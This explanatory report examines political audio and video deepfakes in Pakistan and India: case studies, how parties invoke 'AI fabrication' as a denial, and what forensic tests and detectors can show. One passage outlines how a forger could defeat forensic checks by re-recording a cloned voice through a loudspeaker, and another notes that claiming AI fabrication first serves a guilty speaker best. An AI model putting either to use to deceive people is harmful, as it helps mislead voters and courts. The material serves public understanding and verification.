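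Experts who agree that a voice recording is fake may still disagree about how somebody made it. In a clip that circulated in 2024, a voice like Joe Biden's said that he had removed Imran Khan from power because Khan "was not carrying USA interests". Full Fact's *Audio clip of Joe Biden saying he 'removed Imran Khan from power'* (2024) collected several opinions. A linguist thought the grammar alone ruled out a native speaker of standard English. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, classified the voice as AI-generated. Analysts working with the human rights group WITNESS thought somebody had more likely spliced it together from real speech, though background music made this hard to judge.

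### Sexual deepfakes of women politicians

Azma Bukhari, a PML-N politician, is the information minister of Punjab, Pakistan's largest province. In 2024 a deepfake video spread that put her face on the sexualised body of an Indian actor. She told AFP that she was depressed and went quiet for days, according to South Asia Times' *Deepfake Videos Target Women Leaders in Pakistan*.

A fake confession loses most of its force once people know that the speaker never made it, but a sexual deepfake can humiliate a woman even if every viewer knows it is fake. Complaining about the video also draws more attention to it. Bukhari said that each time she goes to court, she has to tell people again that the video is fake.

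She petitioned the Lahore High Court in July 2024. The court disposed of the petition in March 2025, after investigators reported on the case, according to Business Recorder's *LHC FB disposes of Azma's plea* (2025). A criminal case over the video's circulation continued. Dawn's *Lahore High Court grants bail to Falak Javed* (2026) reports that the court granted bail to two suspects on 20 April 2026, including the PTI social media activist Falak Javed. The allegations against both remain unproved.

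Bukhari's case is part of a wider pattern. UNDP's *When Knowing What Is Real Saves Lives* reports that iVerify Pakistan, a fact-checking project at a journalism centre in Karachi, found that people were using AI to create new forms of abuse against women, especially those in public life.

### Cloned voices that parties admit to using

In December 2023, before the boycott fakes appeared, PTI released a four-minute speech in an AI clone of Imran Khan's voice, over footage of his old rallies. Khan was in prison at the time. Global Voices reported that the video carried a disclaimer saying the voice was AI-generated. According to *Things are absolutely bonkers in Pakistan right now* (Sloan, 2024), PTI's social media team made its videos from Khan's notes and written scripts, using software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. More AI messages appeared on Khan's X account during the campaign.

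After the vote, PTI released a victory speech in an AI clone of Khan's voice, with a disclaimer identifying the voice as AI-generated. The speech claimed that PTI had won "a two-thirds majority", although officials were still counting. When Briefly published *AI-generated party video has Khan claiming victory in Pakistan election*, Khan's supporters had won 88 of the 251 seats declared. PTI alleged that it had lost the rest to rigging.

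These speeches let Khan reach voters from prison, and PTI was open about using AI to make them. They also accustomed Pakistanis to hearing him in a synthetic voice, which probably made the fake boycott message easier to believe. Because the party's own messages were synthetic too, listeners couldn't reject the fake one based on signs of AI. They could instead check the source, since PTI's official accounts had released the speeches and denied the boycott.

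Indian campaigns have also used AI openly. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 37 people in India just after the 2024 election, including political consultants, influencers and fact-checkers. The researchers sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal praised or attacked its subject. Creators more often made the use of AI obvious, through labels or a cartoonish style, partly to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. Fact-checkers and journalists had expected hidden attacks. One technology reporter told the researchers that deepfakes in India had ended up being used for voter outreach and political memes.

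These interviews are better evidence about open uses of AI than about secret ones. The researchers found interviewees through contacts and recommendations, and a consultant who had made an illegal fake would have had little reason to discuss it.

### How common the fakes are

Interaksyon's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* reports that during India's 2024 election, Kiran Garimella, a Rutgers University researcher who studies WhatsApp in India, estimated that "maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen was AI-generated. Garimella and Simon Chauchard had studied about 2,000 viral messages that rural users donated in late 2023, and found AI-generated content in at most about 1% of them.

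Ordinary falsehoods were much more common than AI fabrications. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2024) examined 604 messages that WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times", meaning each had passed through a chain of at least five people. More than a quarter were misinformation. But the messages came from 31 young Hindu men in a single village in Jharkhand, so they can't represent India as a whole. They also date from mid-2023, before voice cloning became as cheap and convincing as it is now.

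The fact-checker BOOM published 97 fact-checks of AI material in 2023, 108 in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026). AI material rose from 8.35 per cent of all its fact-checks in 2024 to 20.5 per cent in 2025, partly because the total fell from about 1,290 to 1,067. Had the total stayed the same, the 2025 share would have been about 17 per cent.

Much of this material had little to do with politics. Seventy-eight of the 219 fact-checks concerned "AI slop", such as a 120-foot snake at a religious festival. Another 45 covered deepfakes of prominent Indians, about half of them military leaders. Nine of BOOM's 77 fact-checks on the Bihar state election covered deepfakes of political leaders.

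In Pakistan, iVerify collected 1,026 doubtful claims between December 2023 and November 2025 and checked 513 of them. It judged 78.2 per cent false and 19.7 per cent misleading, but these figures include claims that did not involve AI. According to Dunya News, the journalism centre that runs the project called 2025 a turning point for AI-led misinformation.

During India's 2026 state elections, The Quint traced at least 19 AI visuals that social media users had posted without labels between January and April. That count includes only what its team found. In Assam, a study reported by BOOM examined more than 2,400 Facebook, Instagram and X posts from November 2025 to early April 2026. At least 432 of them, about 18 per cent, were probably AI-generated, and these had more than 45 million views in total. Some showed the Congress leader Gaurav Gogoi singing Pakistan's national anthem. The percentage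 covers only the posts examined during that campaign, and an ordinary user may have seen far fewer fakes.

These counts don't measure how often people fake private conversations, because fact-checkers choose which claims to examine. A fabricated phone call may never appear in their totals, since there is no original to check it against.

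## How politicians and parties use the claim of fabrication

Politicians who call a recording fake can mean different things. Some deny that the voice is theirs, while others admit that it is but say someone manipulated the recording. Refuting each claim requires different evidence.

| Denial | What it concedes | What would refute it | What the speaker loses if refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not my voice" | Nothing | A witness to the conversation, or a match with known samples of the voice | Nearly everything, having denied the whole event |
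| "My words, joined together" | The voice, and that the speaker said each piece at some time | The unbroken original | The defence, having already admitted the voice |
| "My words, out of context" | The recording itself | The full conversation, if the missing parts don't change the meaning | An argument about meaning, and little else |
| "Made with AI" | Nothing | The original file and device, and somebody who was there | Credibility, and perhaps a lawsuit from anyone the speaker accused of forgery |

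The claim that a recording was made with AI is harder to disprove than a simple denial that the voice is the speaker's. Forensic speaker comparison, which checks a disputed voice against a known sample, can expose a speaker who blames a mimic. It is much less useful when the speaker blames a voice clone, because a good clone should also match the sample. Ordinary listeners are even less reliable. GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes* (2024), a guide from a network of investigative journalists, warned that voters can't reliably detect cloned speech.

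The order of these denials also matters. A politician who first claims that a recording is AI-generated can switch to calling it spliced if a laboratory finds no synthesis, and then to saying it was taken out of context if the laboratory finds no splicing either. The reverse is much harder, because a politician who has explained what a remark meant can't easily claim never to have made it. A guilty speaker who expects the original recording to stay hidden therefore does best to claim AI fabrication first, because that concedes the least.

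### Two clips of a finance minister

In April 2023 K. Annamalai, then the BJP's leader in Tamil Nadu, publicised two short recordings attributed to Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, the state's finance minister and a member of the ruling DMK. In one, a noisy clip of less than half a minute, the voice said that the chief minister's son and son-in-law had amassed 30,000 crore rupees (about $3.6 billion). Nobody has proved the allegation. In the other, a longer and clearer clip, the voice criticised the DMK and praised the BJP.

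Thiaga Rajan said that two recordings, one about corruption and one about the BJP, were fabricated and that software could now produce such audio. He also published his own technical analysis of the corruption clip. The news site Rest of World then sent both recordings to independent deepfake specialists and reported their findings in July 2023. The specialists judged the clip about the BJP authentic. They thought somebody might have tampered with the corruption clip, but its quality was too poor for them to be sure.

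These results count against Thiaga Rajan's blanket denial, but they refute him mainly on the less damaging recording. A minister can survive having praised a rival party more easily than having accused the chief minister's family of corruption. An authentic clip from the same leaker makes the noisy one somewhat more believable, because it suggests that the leaker had access to real conversations. It doesn't prove that the noisy one is authentic, since a forger with one real recording would have good reason to release a fake with it.

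The chief minister, M. K. Stalin, had already moved Thiaga Rajan from finance to the less powerful information technology ministry in May 2023. Stalin had dismissed the affair as cheap politics, and the move doesn't show that he believed the tapes were genuine. A party leader may demote a minister simply because a dispute has become embarrassing.

### The Sandeshkhali video

Early in 2024, women in Sandeshkhali, a group of river islands in West Bengal, accused a local Trinamool Congress leader and his associates of sexual abuse and land seizure. The BJP made the accusations central to its campaign in the state. On 4 May, in the middle of the national election, Trinamool publicised a hidden-camera video more than half an hour long. A man who appeared to be Gangadhar Kayal, a local BJP leader, said in the video that Suvendu Adhikari, the BJP's most prominent politician in the state, had prompted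 women to make false rape allegations.

Kayal said that somebody had used AI to alter his face and voice, and complained to the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI). Adhikari also called the video doctored. Such a forgery would have been harder to make than the one Thiaga Rajan alleged, because the forger would have had to keep a face, a voice and a room consistent for half an hour with the technology of early 2024. That makes it less likely that the whole video was fabricated. But a forger could have changed only the few sentences that mattered, so the video's length doesn't show whether those sentences are real.

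The best evidence would have been the raw footage and testimony from whoever held the camera. Kayal took the matter to the CBI, an agency of the BJP-led central government, while Trinamool's state government controlled the local police. The constituency voted on 1 June, four weeks after the video appeared, which left little time for the CBI or the police to investigate.

Within days of the video, a local woman who had complained of rape said that BJP workers had got her to sign a blank sheet of paper. The BJP said Trinamool was pressuring complainants to withdraw their complaints. The woman's statement gave some support to what the man in the video said, but didn't establish that he was Kayal. Even if the video was genuine, one local politician's account couldn't prove that every woman's complaint was false.

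### The ₹500 crore clip

Manoj Jarange leads a campaign for quotas in government jobs and education for the Marathas, a large community in Maharashtra. On 22 October 2026 he played reporters a recording that he said showed a conspiracy to destroy his movement. *Uday Samant demands SIT, forensic probe into audio clip* (Prokerala, 2026) reports that the recording lasted 32 minutes and translates one line as "Rs 500 crore [5 billion rupees] has already reached Manoj Jarange through Shrikant Shinde." Shrikant Shinde is a member of parliament and the son of Eknath Shinde, the state's deputy chief minister. Eknath Shinde leads the Shiv Sena faction that governs Maharashtra in alliance with the BJP. The chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis, is from the BJP.

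Jarange was publicising an allegation that he himself had taken a bribe. He denies receiving the money, and Eknath Shinde denies taking or giving any.

News reports differ on who supposedly paid. In *Maharashtra Politics Erupts Over Manoj Jarange's ₹500 Crore Audio Clip* (Mhamunkar, 2026), the speakers say that Shinde paid Jarange. *Manoj Jarange Patil ₹500 Crore Audio Clip Row* (Dodmani, 2026), in the same newspaper, reports that two women on the recording say the BJP gave Shinde the money to manage Jarange. In Dodmani's version, the BJP and its ally were buying off a protest leader together, whereas in Mhamunkar's, Shinde could have been paying a man who was attacking the BJP. The translated line, that the money passed through Shrikant Shinde, fits either version. According to Prokerala, the speaker adds that Jarange's "primary personal target remains Devendra Fadnavis and the BJP", which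 is odd if the BJP had paid for his silence.

According to Mhamunkar, the rest of the conversation is about election tactics, including whether Jarange's influence could help the BJP, how to counter his growing support in the Marathwada region, and why some of the party's legislators were reluctant to criticise him. Mhamunkar dates the recording to October 2014, shortly before a state election. The year should almost certainly be 2024, since Jarange became a major figure only in 2023.

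#### Who is speaking

Jarange refused to name the speakers and said that identifying them was the job of the state's leaders and the prime minister. Uday Samant, a Shiv Sena minister, said they were BJP leaders. One of the voices allegedly belongs to Atul Bhatkhalkar, a BJP legislator, who told Mhamunkar that the clip was AI-generated and that "it needs to be investigated." Harshvardhan Sapkal, state president of the rival Congress party, listed four other people whom he described as named in the clip and close to Fadnavis, according to *Mumbai Police form SIT to probe Rs 500-crore audio tape allegations* (Suryawanshi, 2026). Even if he is right, that doesn't show that the four took part in the conversation.

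Bhatkhalkar's denial deserves more weight than his party's, because he would know whether he had said the words, while other BJP politicians could only take his word for it. Jarange calls the clip "100 per cent authentic", according to Prokerala's *Maha* (2026), but he got it from a source and doesn't say that he was present. He also argued that nobody could fabricate such a long recording with AI, as Mhamunkar reported in *Manoj Jarange-Patil ₹500 Crore Audio Clip Row*. This argument is weak because voice-cloning software can read out a long script, although a longer fake gives an examiner more chances to find a mistake.

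#### Why the BJP called it AI

The BJP first asked for an investigation into whether the audio was genuine or AI-generated, according to Hindustan Times' *Activist Jarange-Patil accuses BJP of conspiring against him* (2026). Two days later, it accused Sanjay Raut, a leader of the rival Shiv Sena faction, of faking it. In Hindustan Times' summary, the party claimed the aim was to divide the ruling alliance and advance the agenda of Rahul Gandhi, the Congress leader. That motive would explain why an opponent might want such a fake, but it isn't evidence that anyone made one. No laboratory had reported between the BJP's request and its accusation.

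Raut said that a BJP legislator had leaked the clip, which implies that it is real. Mid-Day reported that Jarange ruled out any involvement by Raut. He also said that AI "should not be used as a pretext to evade the issue", according to Webindia123's *A larger network might be operating behind this* (2026).

#### How the allies divided

The BJP called the clip an AI fake, but Shinde's party treated the conversation as possibly real and blamed the BJP, its alliance partner. Agreeing that the clip was fake would have cleared Shinde and protected the alliance. "If the audio clip is true, then it is very unfortunate," Samant said, calling it part of a conspiracy to defame Shinde. Another Shiv Sena leader, Ramdas Kadam, accused BJP insiders of working with Jarange to "finish" Shinde politically, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Audio Clip Row* (2026).

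The parties were really disputing two questions: whether the conversation took place, and whether anybody paid the money.

| | Did the conversation take place? | Did anybody pay? |
|---|---|---|
| BJP | No, AI made it | Asked Jarange to complain formally and submit evidence |
| Shinde's Shiv Sena | Perhaps, between BJP leaders | No |
| Jarange | Yes | No |
| Raut | Yes, and a BJP legislator leaked it | Asked for a national agency to investigate |

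A laboratory can help establish whether the recording is genuine, but not whether the speakers' claims are true. People in a genuine recording can lie, boast or repeat gossip, and Jarange needs listeners to believe roughly that about these speakers. Raut's request for an investigation by the Enforcement Directorate, the national agency for financial crime, was better suited to testing the claims, because moving 5 billion rupees should leave some trace. However, the agency answers to the BJP-led central government, so a finding that no money moved would meet the usual suspicion.

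#### The investigation

Fadnavis ordered a forensic investigation on 23 October. Three days later, Mumbai's police commissioner formed a three-member special investigation team to test the audio, trace its origin and identify the voices. Jarange objected that the officer in charge, Shailesh Balkawade, had once been police chief in Jarange's home district and was considered close to Fadnavis. Nobody has shown that Balkawade is biased, but such a complaint was likely because the police of a BJP-led government are deciding whether a recording that embarrasses the BJP is real.

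Jarange also began to prepare for an unwelcome result. Free Press Journal's *Manoj Jarange Fears ₹500 Crore Audio Clip May Be Declared Fake* reported that he would watch the investigation for a month. His fear may be justified, but voicing it in advance lets him reject a finding that the clip is fake, whether or not the finding is honest.

By early November, two weeks after the press conference, the team still did not have the recording it was supposed to test and had written to Jarange asking for it. He offered to hand it over and identify his source if Fadnavis and Shinde promised in front of journalists that the source's life would not be in danger, according to the Hindi news site Swarnim Pradesh (2026). Pudhari News' *Manoj Jarange : ऑडिओ क्लिप देण्यास तयार* (2026) reported the same condition on 5 November. Neither outlet reported any forensic result.

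### How a forensic test becomes a delay

Everyone in the Maharashtra dispute asked for an investigation, including people who expected opposite findings. The request was easy to make because a politician who demands a test sounds confident and can decline further questions until the result arrives, while the press moves on to other stories.

The commissioner's order set no deadline for the police team's report. Sapkal, who belongs to a rival party, complained that the investigation could therefore "drag on for an indefinite period". A test can also be used to stall even when the laboratory works quickly, because the report usually goes to the police or a court. Officials who control it can announce a helpful result and withhold an unhelpful one. If listeners know that officials do this, a long silence is some evidence that the result was unhelpful.

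Silence is weak evidence because it can also have innocent causes. Laboratories have backlogs, and investigators often keep evidence confidential until a trial. The person with the recording may also be causing the delay. The Hindi newspaper Jagran reported in October 2026 that, in a case in the northern state of Uttarakhand, the CBI had received only two and a half minutes of a recording that a woman said was 48 minutes long. An examiner can't rule out a misleading cut without the rest of the recording.

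Even when a forensic report exists, the people who need it may struggle to get access. In a case about tapes attributed to N. Biren Singh, the former BJP chief minister of Manipur, the Supreme Court at one stage directed that the parties receive a laboratory's report in a sealed cover, The Wire reported. The group that brought the case needed a court order in August 2026 to see the newest report, according to *Biren Singh Audio Clips Manipulated, Says NFSU Analysis* (Bakshi, 2026).

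A politician who sincerely wants an answer can make delay harder by agreeing on a laboratory with the other side, setting a date and promising to publish the whole report, all before the result is known. Publishing the exact questions put to the laboratory would also help, because "Is this AI?" is a much narrower question than "Did this conversation happen?"

### "Our phones are tapped" and "the audio is fake"

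In early July 2022, three months after Imran Khan lost power, a recording of a phone call spread in Pakistan. In it, a voice attributed to his wife, Bushra Bibi, told Arslan Khalid, who worked on PTI's social media, to have the party's accounts call its opponents traitors. Fawad Chaudhry, a former information minister who often spoke for PTI, said the audio was fabricated. PTI politicians also complained that somebody was tapping her phone.

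These replies are in tension. A forger can invent a call with a voice clone or a mimic without tapping anything. So complaining that somebody tapped this particular call implies that the call took place and that the recording at least started from real audio.

A politician can honestly claim both that a recording is fabricated and that their phone was tapped. An eavesdropper could have edited a harmless conversation to make it damaging, or used months of recorded calls to splice words together or clone the politician's voice. The politician may also have good reason to think the phone is tapped without knowing where a particular clip came from. Members of a party may also speak without consulting one another, so one member's complaint about tapping shouldn't count as another's admission that a recording is real.

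Knowing whether the call took place and which words the speaker did not say would separate most of these possibilities. Someone whose real conversation had been edited could often supply both facts. PTI alleged fabrication in general terms without addressing either point, and nobody produced an original recording that could have settled the matter, so the tape remains unproved.

PTI's side took a clearer position on a later call. After a conversation between Bushra Bibi and the lawyer Latif Khosa leaked in late 2023, she went to court over the surveillance. One would expect that complaint about a real private call, and it allowed a judge to investigate the tapping without first deciding what the words meant.

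Khan's response to the leaks of September 2022 also changed. He welcomed the first clip about the diplomatic cable and said that the cable itself should come out too. He later called many of the clips doctored but didn't say which ones, so it was unclear whether he still accepted the first.

### One standard for rivals and another for friends

The same parties appear on both sides of these disputes.

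| Recording | Who relied on it | Who called it false |
|---|---|---|
| Bushra Bibi call, July 2022 | PTI's opponents | PTI |
| Prime minister's office clips, September 2022 | PTI | Sharif's side did not |
| Thiaga Rajan clips, 2023 | BJP | Thiaga Rajan |
| Sandeshkhali video, May 2024 | Trinamool | BJP |
| Sule and Patole voice notes, November 2024 | BJP | Supriya Sule |
| ₹500 crore clip, October 2026 | Jarange and opposition politicians | BJP |

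This pattern doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest, because some clips are real and others aren't, and a party could in principle have been right every time. A fairer test is whether a party demands the same proof regardless of which side a recording hurts.

The BJP in Maharashtra has been quicker to question a recording that hurt it than recordings that hurt its rivals. In November 2024 it presented the Sule and Patole voice notes, most of them probably AI fabrications, as proof against its rivals. When a recording embarrassed the party itself in October 2026, its first response was to ask whether the audio was AI-generated, a sensible question that it could also have asked in 2024. The BJP in Tamil Nadu did better, at least on procedure, when its leaders asked the state's governor for a forensic examination of the corruption clip that Annamalai had publicised.

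Fawad Chaudhry also applied a double standard. He dismissed the Bushra Bibi call in July 2022 but publicised the anonymous leak from Shehbaz Sharif's office that September. Sharif's ministers are the exception in the table because they defended what the voices said instead of denying the tapes. They may have thought the conversations were fairly harmless, or known that too many people had been in the room for a denial to work.

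These cases are prominent ones, so they can't show how often parties behave this way, but the incentives are clear enough. A party that spreads a fake about a rival can later say it was misled, usually after the vote, and one that denies a real recording may never be confronted with the original. Either mistake does the party little harm. Asking for proof of a rival's tape, however, means giving up a day or two of headlines that damage the rival, and politicians who want to be careful are competing with others who don't wait.

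### When the denial is true

The victim of a fake recording usually starts with the same denial as a liar, because there isn't much else to say. Supriya Sule's denial in 2024 was as flat as the BJP's in 2026, and the tests supported her.

In August 2026, an Instagram page posted audio in which PTI Senator Mashal Yousafzai appeared to accuse Salman Akram Raja, the party's secretary general, of taking money in connection with candidates for a lawyers' election. The setting, a quarrel in a party WhatsApp group, was believable. Soch Fact Check reported that one detection tool gave the recording high scores for AI and that a second analysis judged it likely AI-generated. Detection scores aren't proof, but anyone who took a denial from Raja as a sign of guilt would probably have been wrong.

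Innocent politicians can also behave in ways that look suspicious. They may blame AI when the forger used a human mimic, because they don't know how the recording was made. They have no original recording to produce, and a politician who makes hundreds of calls a month may be unsure whether a particular call took place. Some would refuse to give a voice sample to a police force controlled by their opponents.

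A speaker's actions after the first denial are more informative if they would be risky for a liar. The speaker can deny the words under oath, release phone records for the day in question, or let an examiner whom the other side trusts search the phone. A guilty politician can do these things too, but at a greater risk of exposure than an innocent one. Handing over a phone may also reveal other private conversations, even if the speaker is innocent, so refusing to do so proves very little.

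## What forensic examination can and cannot show

A forensic examiner can investigate whether a file is the original, whether anyone has edited it, whose voice is on it, and whether AI synthesised the speech. A reassuring answer to any one of these questions does not rule out fakery. A news report may nevertheless say that a laboratory found a recording "genuine" when the laboratory answered a much narrower question.

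| Question | Reassuring answer | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the file original? | Yes, it came straight from the device | The device recorded a mimic, or a loudspeaker playing a fake |
| Has anyone edited it? | No tampering found | AI generated the whole conversation in one piece, so it has no joins |
| Whose voice is it? | It matches the minister's | It is a clone of the minister's voice |
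| Did AI synthesise it? | No sign of synthesis | Somebody spliced real speech together, or hired a mimic |

Suppose a forger clones a minister's voice, generates a speech, plays it through a good loudspeaker in an ordinary room and records it on a phone. The phone saves an unedited file with the true recording date and device name, and the room's echo is real and continuous. An examiner who looks only for edits would correctly report none, and a speaker comparison might well match the voice to the minister's.

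Ruling out manipulation is also harder than finding it. One clear splice proves that somebody edited a recording, but an examiner who finds no splice may have missed one, or may have a copy too poor to reveal it. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2026) describes a case from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a WITNESS scheme that passes suspicious clips from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic specialists. A Ghanaian vice-presidential candidate had dismissed a video of his own public speech as a deepfake. The specialists confirmed that the video was authentic but struggled to support this with evidence.

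### Examining the file and the sound

Most leaked clips reach an examiner as a copy from WhatsApp or another app, which limits what each method can do.

| Method | What the examiner needs | What a WhatsApp copy does |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The original file, or a hash that someone took from it earlier | Changes the hash if the app compresses the sound again |
| Metadata | The file as the device saved it | Removes most of it |
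| Compression traces | A file that few programs have saved again | Covers the old traces with new ones |
| Background noise and echo | Audible pauses, and enough sound on either side of a suspected join | Discards faint sounds |
| Mains hum | Several minutes of sound and a log of the grid's frequency | Weakens the hum or removes it |
| Speaker comparison | Clear speech, and known samples from similar conditions | Removes some detail, but much of the voice survives |
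| Deepfake detector | Only the file, though results are better if it resembles the detector's training examples | Hides some traces of synthesis |

Police who compute a file's hash when they seize a phone can show a court years later that the file has not changed since. The hash can't show what happened to the file before then. A source can help an examiner by sending the recording as a document in WhatsApp, because the app then passes on the file unchanged.

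An examiner can check a file's metadata by making a test recording on the same model of phone and comparing how the two files are organised. If a recording supposedly came straight from a phone but its metadata names an editing program, somebody has re-saved it, perhaps only to trim it. Metadata that looks right is weaker evidence, because free software can rewrite it.

Compression traces are harder to forge. Formats such as MP3 divide sound into frames a few hundredths of a second long and discard detail that listeners are unlikely to notice. If somebody cuts out a sentence and saves the file again, the old frames may no longer line up across the cut, and an examiner can sometimes find the break. Signs of double compression would be suspicious in a recording said to be untouched, but they are normal in a clip from WhatsApp.

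Echoes and background noise can also reveal a splice. Rooms echo differently, so speech recorded in two rooms usually sounds different on either side of a join. The sound of a ceiling fan may cut out in the middle of a word. But a forger can cover the joins with continuous traffic noise. Many phones also suppress background noise during calls, which makes a genuine recording sound unnaturally clean between words.

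#### Mains hum

Electricity in Pakistan and India alternates at about 50 cycles per second, and equipment connected to the mains gives off a faint hum at that frequency and its multiples. The frequency drifts slightly as supply and demand change, and the drift is the same across a connected grid at any given moment. An examiner can extract the hum from a recording and compare its drift with a log of the grid's frequency, and a match shows when the recording was made. Even without a log, a sudden jump in the hum can reveal a cut.

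This method could expose the forger with the loudspeaker if the hum came from a day when the minister was abroad. It needs a long recording because a ninety-second pattern may match the log in many places. The ₹500 crore clip from Maharashtra lasts 32 minutes, which is long enough to try. Ordinary phone calls usually filter out the lowest frequencies, including the 50-cycle hum, so an examiner has to rely on its fainter multiples. Power cuts also cause problems because the hum from a generator or a battery inverter doesn't follow the grid.

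### What a voice match means

A phonetician who compares two recordings listens for pronunciation, rhythm and habits of speech, and measures pitch and the resonances of the vocal tract. Speaker comparison software reduces each recording to a list of numbers and calculates how close the two lists are. A person's voice always varies somewhat between recordings, and a speech shouted at a rally is a poor sample to compare with a quiet phone call. The examiner therefore has to judge whether the similarity is more typical of two recordings of the same person or of two different people.

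Forensic scientists express this as a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(E|H1) / P(E|H2)

E is the evidence, here a similarity score that reaches a certain level. H1 is the explanation that the minister spoke, and H2 is a rival explanation, usually that somebody else of the same sex and language spoke. P(E|H1) is the probability of that evidence if H1 is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither explanation.

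Suppose a laboratory reports a "93 per cent match", a figure known from the dispute over the Manipur tapes, and means that 93 out of 100 pairs of recordings of the same person would score this high. If only 1 in 100 pairs of recordings of different people would score this high, the likelihood ratio is 93. If 31 in 100 would, the ratio is only 3. The laboratory could describe both results as a 93 per cent match, so the figure is almost useless without the rate for different speakers.

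The probability that the minister spoke also depends on the other evidence, so neither result means that it is 93 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the other evidence made it 10 per cent likely that the minister spoke, the odds before the test were 1 to 9. A ratio of 93 raises them to 93 to 9, a probability of about 91 per cent, while a ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. The examiner can supply the ratio, but a judge who has heard the whole case is better placed to estimate the starting odds.

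#### When the rival explanation is a clone

The ratio also depends on which rival explanation (H2) the laboratory tested. Most speaker comparisons test whether a different person spoke in their own natural voice. If the minister claims the voice was cloned, H2 has to be that a clone spoke. If 90 out of 100 good clones reach the same score, the ratio falls from 93 to 93/90, or about 1.03, and the match is almost no evidence that the minister spoke.

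In *IndicSynth*, Sharma, Ekbote and Gupta (2025) measured how often cloned voices fool speaker verification software, which checks whether two recordings have the same speaker. They adapted a voice-cloning program to recordings in several Indian languages and tested three freely available verification systems. Each test set contained 10,000 pairs of real recordings of the same person and 10,000 pairs in which one recording was a clone.

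Researchers measure a speaker verification system's equal error rate by adjusting the system until it wrongly accepts the same percentage of fakes as it wrongly rejects of genuine recordings. A perfect system scores 0 per cent, and a coin toss scores 50 per cent. These systems typically score below 10 per cent when the impostor is another human being, even in unfamiliar languages. In tests against voice clones, their error rates ranged from 21.5 to 43.6 per cent across nine languages, including Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. At those settings, a system is between about 1.3 and 3.7 times as likely to report a "match" for the real speaker as for a clone.

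Sharma and colleagues didn't include Urdu or Hindi in this test, and a forensic laboratory may have better software and an experienced phonetician. But politicians' voices are unusually easy to clone.

According to Soch Fact Check, one team working with WITNESS ran the fake clip of Joe Biden talking about Imran Khan through a speaker verification tool, compared it with eight real samples of Biden's voice and concluded that AI had not generated it. If the team relied on the voice being close to Biden's, that was a weak reason to rule out a clone, since a clone is made to sound like the real speaker.

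#### Measurements that fit any conclusion

Likelihood ratios also help expose bad acoustic evidence. In July 2026, clips spread in which Pakistani public figures appeared to announce the death of former cricket captain Wasim Akram, who confirmed that he was alive. Soch Fact Check traced most of the original videos behind the clips and asked its sound engineer to compare the voices. The engineer measured jitter and shimmer, which are small variations in a voice's pitch and loudness. In a clip of cricketer Naseem Shah, both were higher than in the real recording, which the engineer treated as a sign of AI. In a clip of analyst Irshad Bhatti, both were lower, and the engineer said this proved the clip was AI-generated.

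If both high and low jitter count as signs of AI, an examiner would find the sign in real recordings too. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, meaning it barely helps distinguish fake recordings from real ones. The source videos showed that the clips were fake, but an examiner should still decide which result would count against a recording before measuring it.

### What a detector's flag is worth

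Deepfake detectors look for traces of synthesis that people may not hear. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that listeners recognise current synthetic speech as fake only about 69 per cent of the time. Developers train a detector on many real and fake recordings until it can usually tell them apart. The detector then scores each new file and flags it as fake if the score passes a threshold.

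Imagine a detector that catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of real clips. It is tempting to conclude that a flagged clip is 90 per cent likely to be fake. In fact the answer depends on how many of the clips it examines are fake to begin with. If 5 per cent of them are, Bayes' rule gives:

P(fake|flag) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 0.32

It may be easier to follow with 1,000 disputed clips.

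| Share that are fake | Fakes flagged | Real clips flagged | Chance a flagged clip is fake | Chance an unflagged clip is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% | 10% |

The detector is equally good in every row, and a flag always has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.10, or 9. When only 5 per cent of clips are fake, however, there are so many real clips that the false alarms outnumber the fakes caught.

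Nobody knows what share of disputed political recordings in Pakistan or India is AI-generated, so nobody knows which row applies to them. Counts of AI material among viral messages and fact-checks can't be used to estimate it, because they cover a different mix of clips. The share also depends on how often guilty politicians deny real recordings. If they always do, many disputed clips will be real, and more of the flags will be false alarms.

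Running a second detector helps only if its errors differ from the first's. Two independent flags, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, have a combined ratio of 81, which would raise the probability that a recording is synthetic from 5 per cent to 81 per cent. But two detectors trained on the same recordings may both wrongly flag a noisy phone line as synthetic speech, so the second flag would add little.

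### How well detectors perform

#### Failures on real clips from 2024

In 2024 freely available detectors performed very badly outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages that users of social media and the detection website TrueMedia.org had flagged as possibly fake. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real clip, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AASIST, a widely used detector, fell from 1.00 on its original test to 0.43 on these clips, and another detector, RawNet2, fell from 0.99 to 0.53.

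The best commercial detector was right 89 per cent of the time. This figure probably overstates its accuracy, because commercial detectors helped determine some of the labels they were tested against. When the researchers couldn't settle a recording's status from its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

The accuracy of the detectors AASIST and RawNet2 rose greatly, to 84 and 82 per cent, after Chandra and colleagues trained them on some of the new clips. Much of the problem had been outdated training data. Even then, background music cut accuracy by about 18 per cent and made detectors miss many more fakes. Non-English speech cut accuracy by about 7 per cent.

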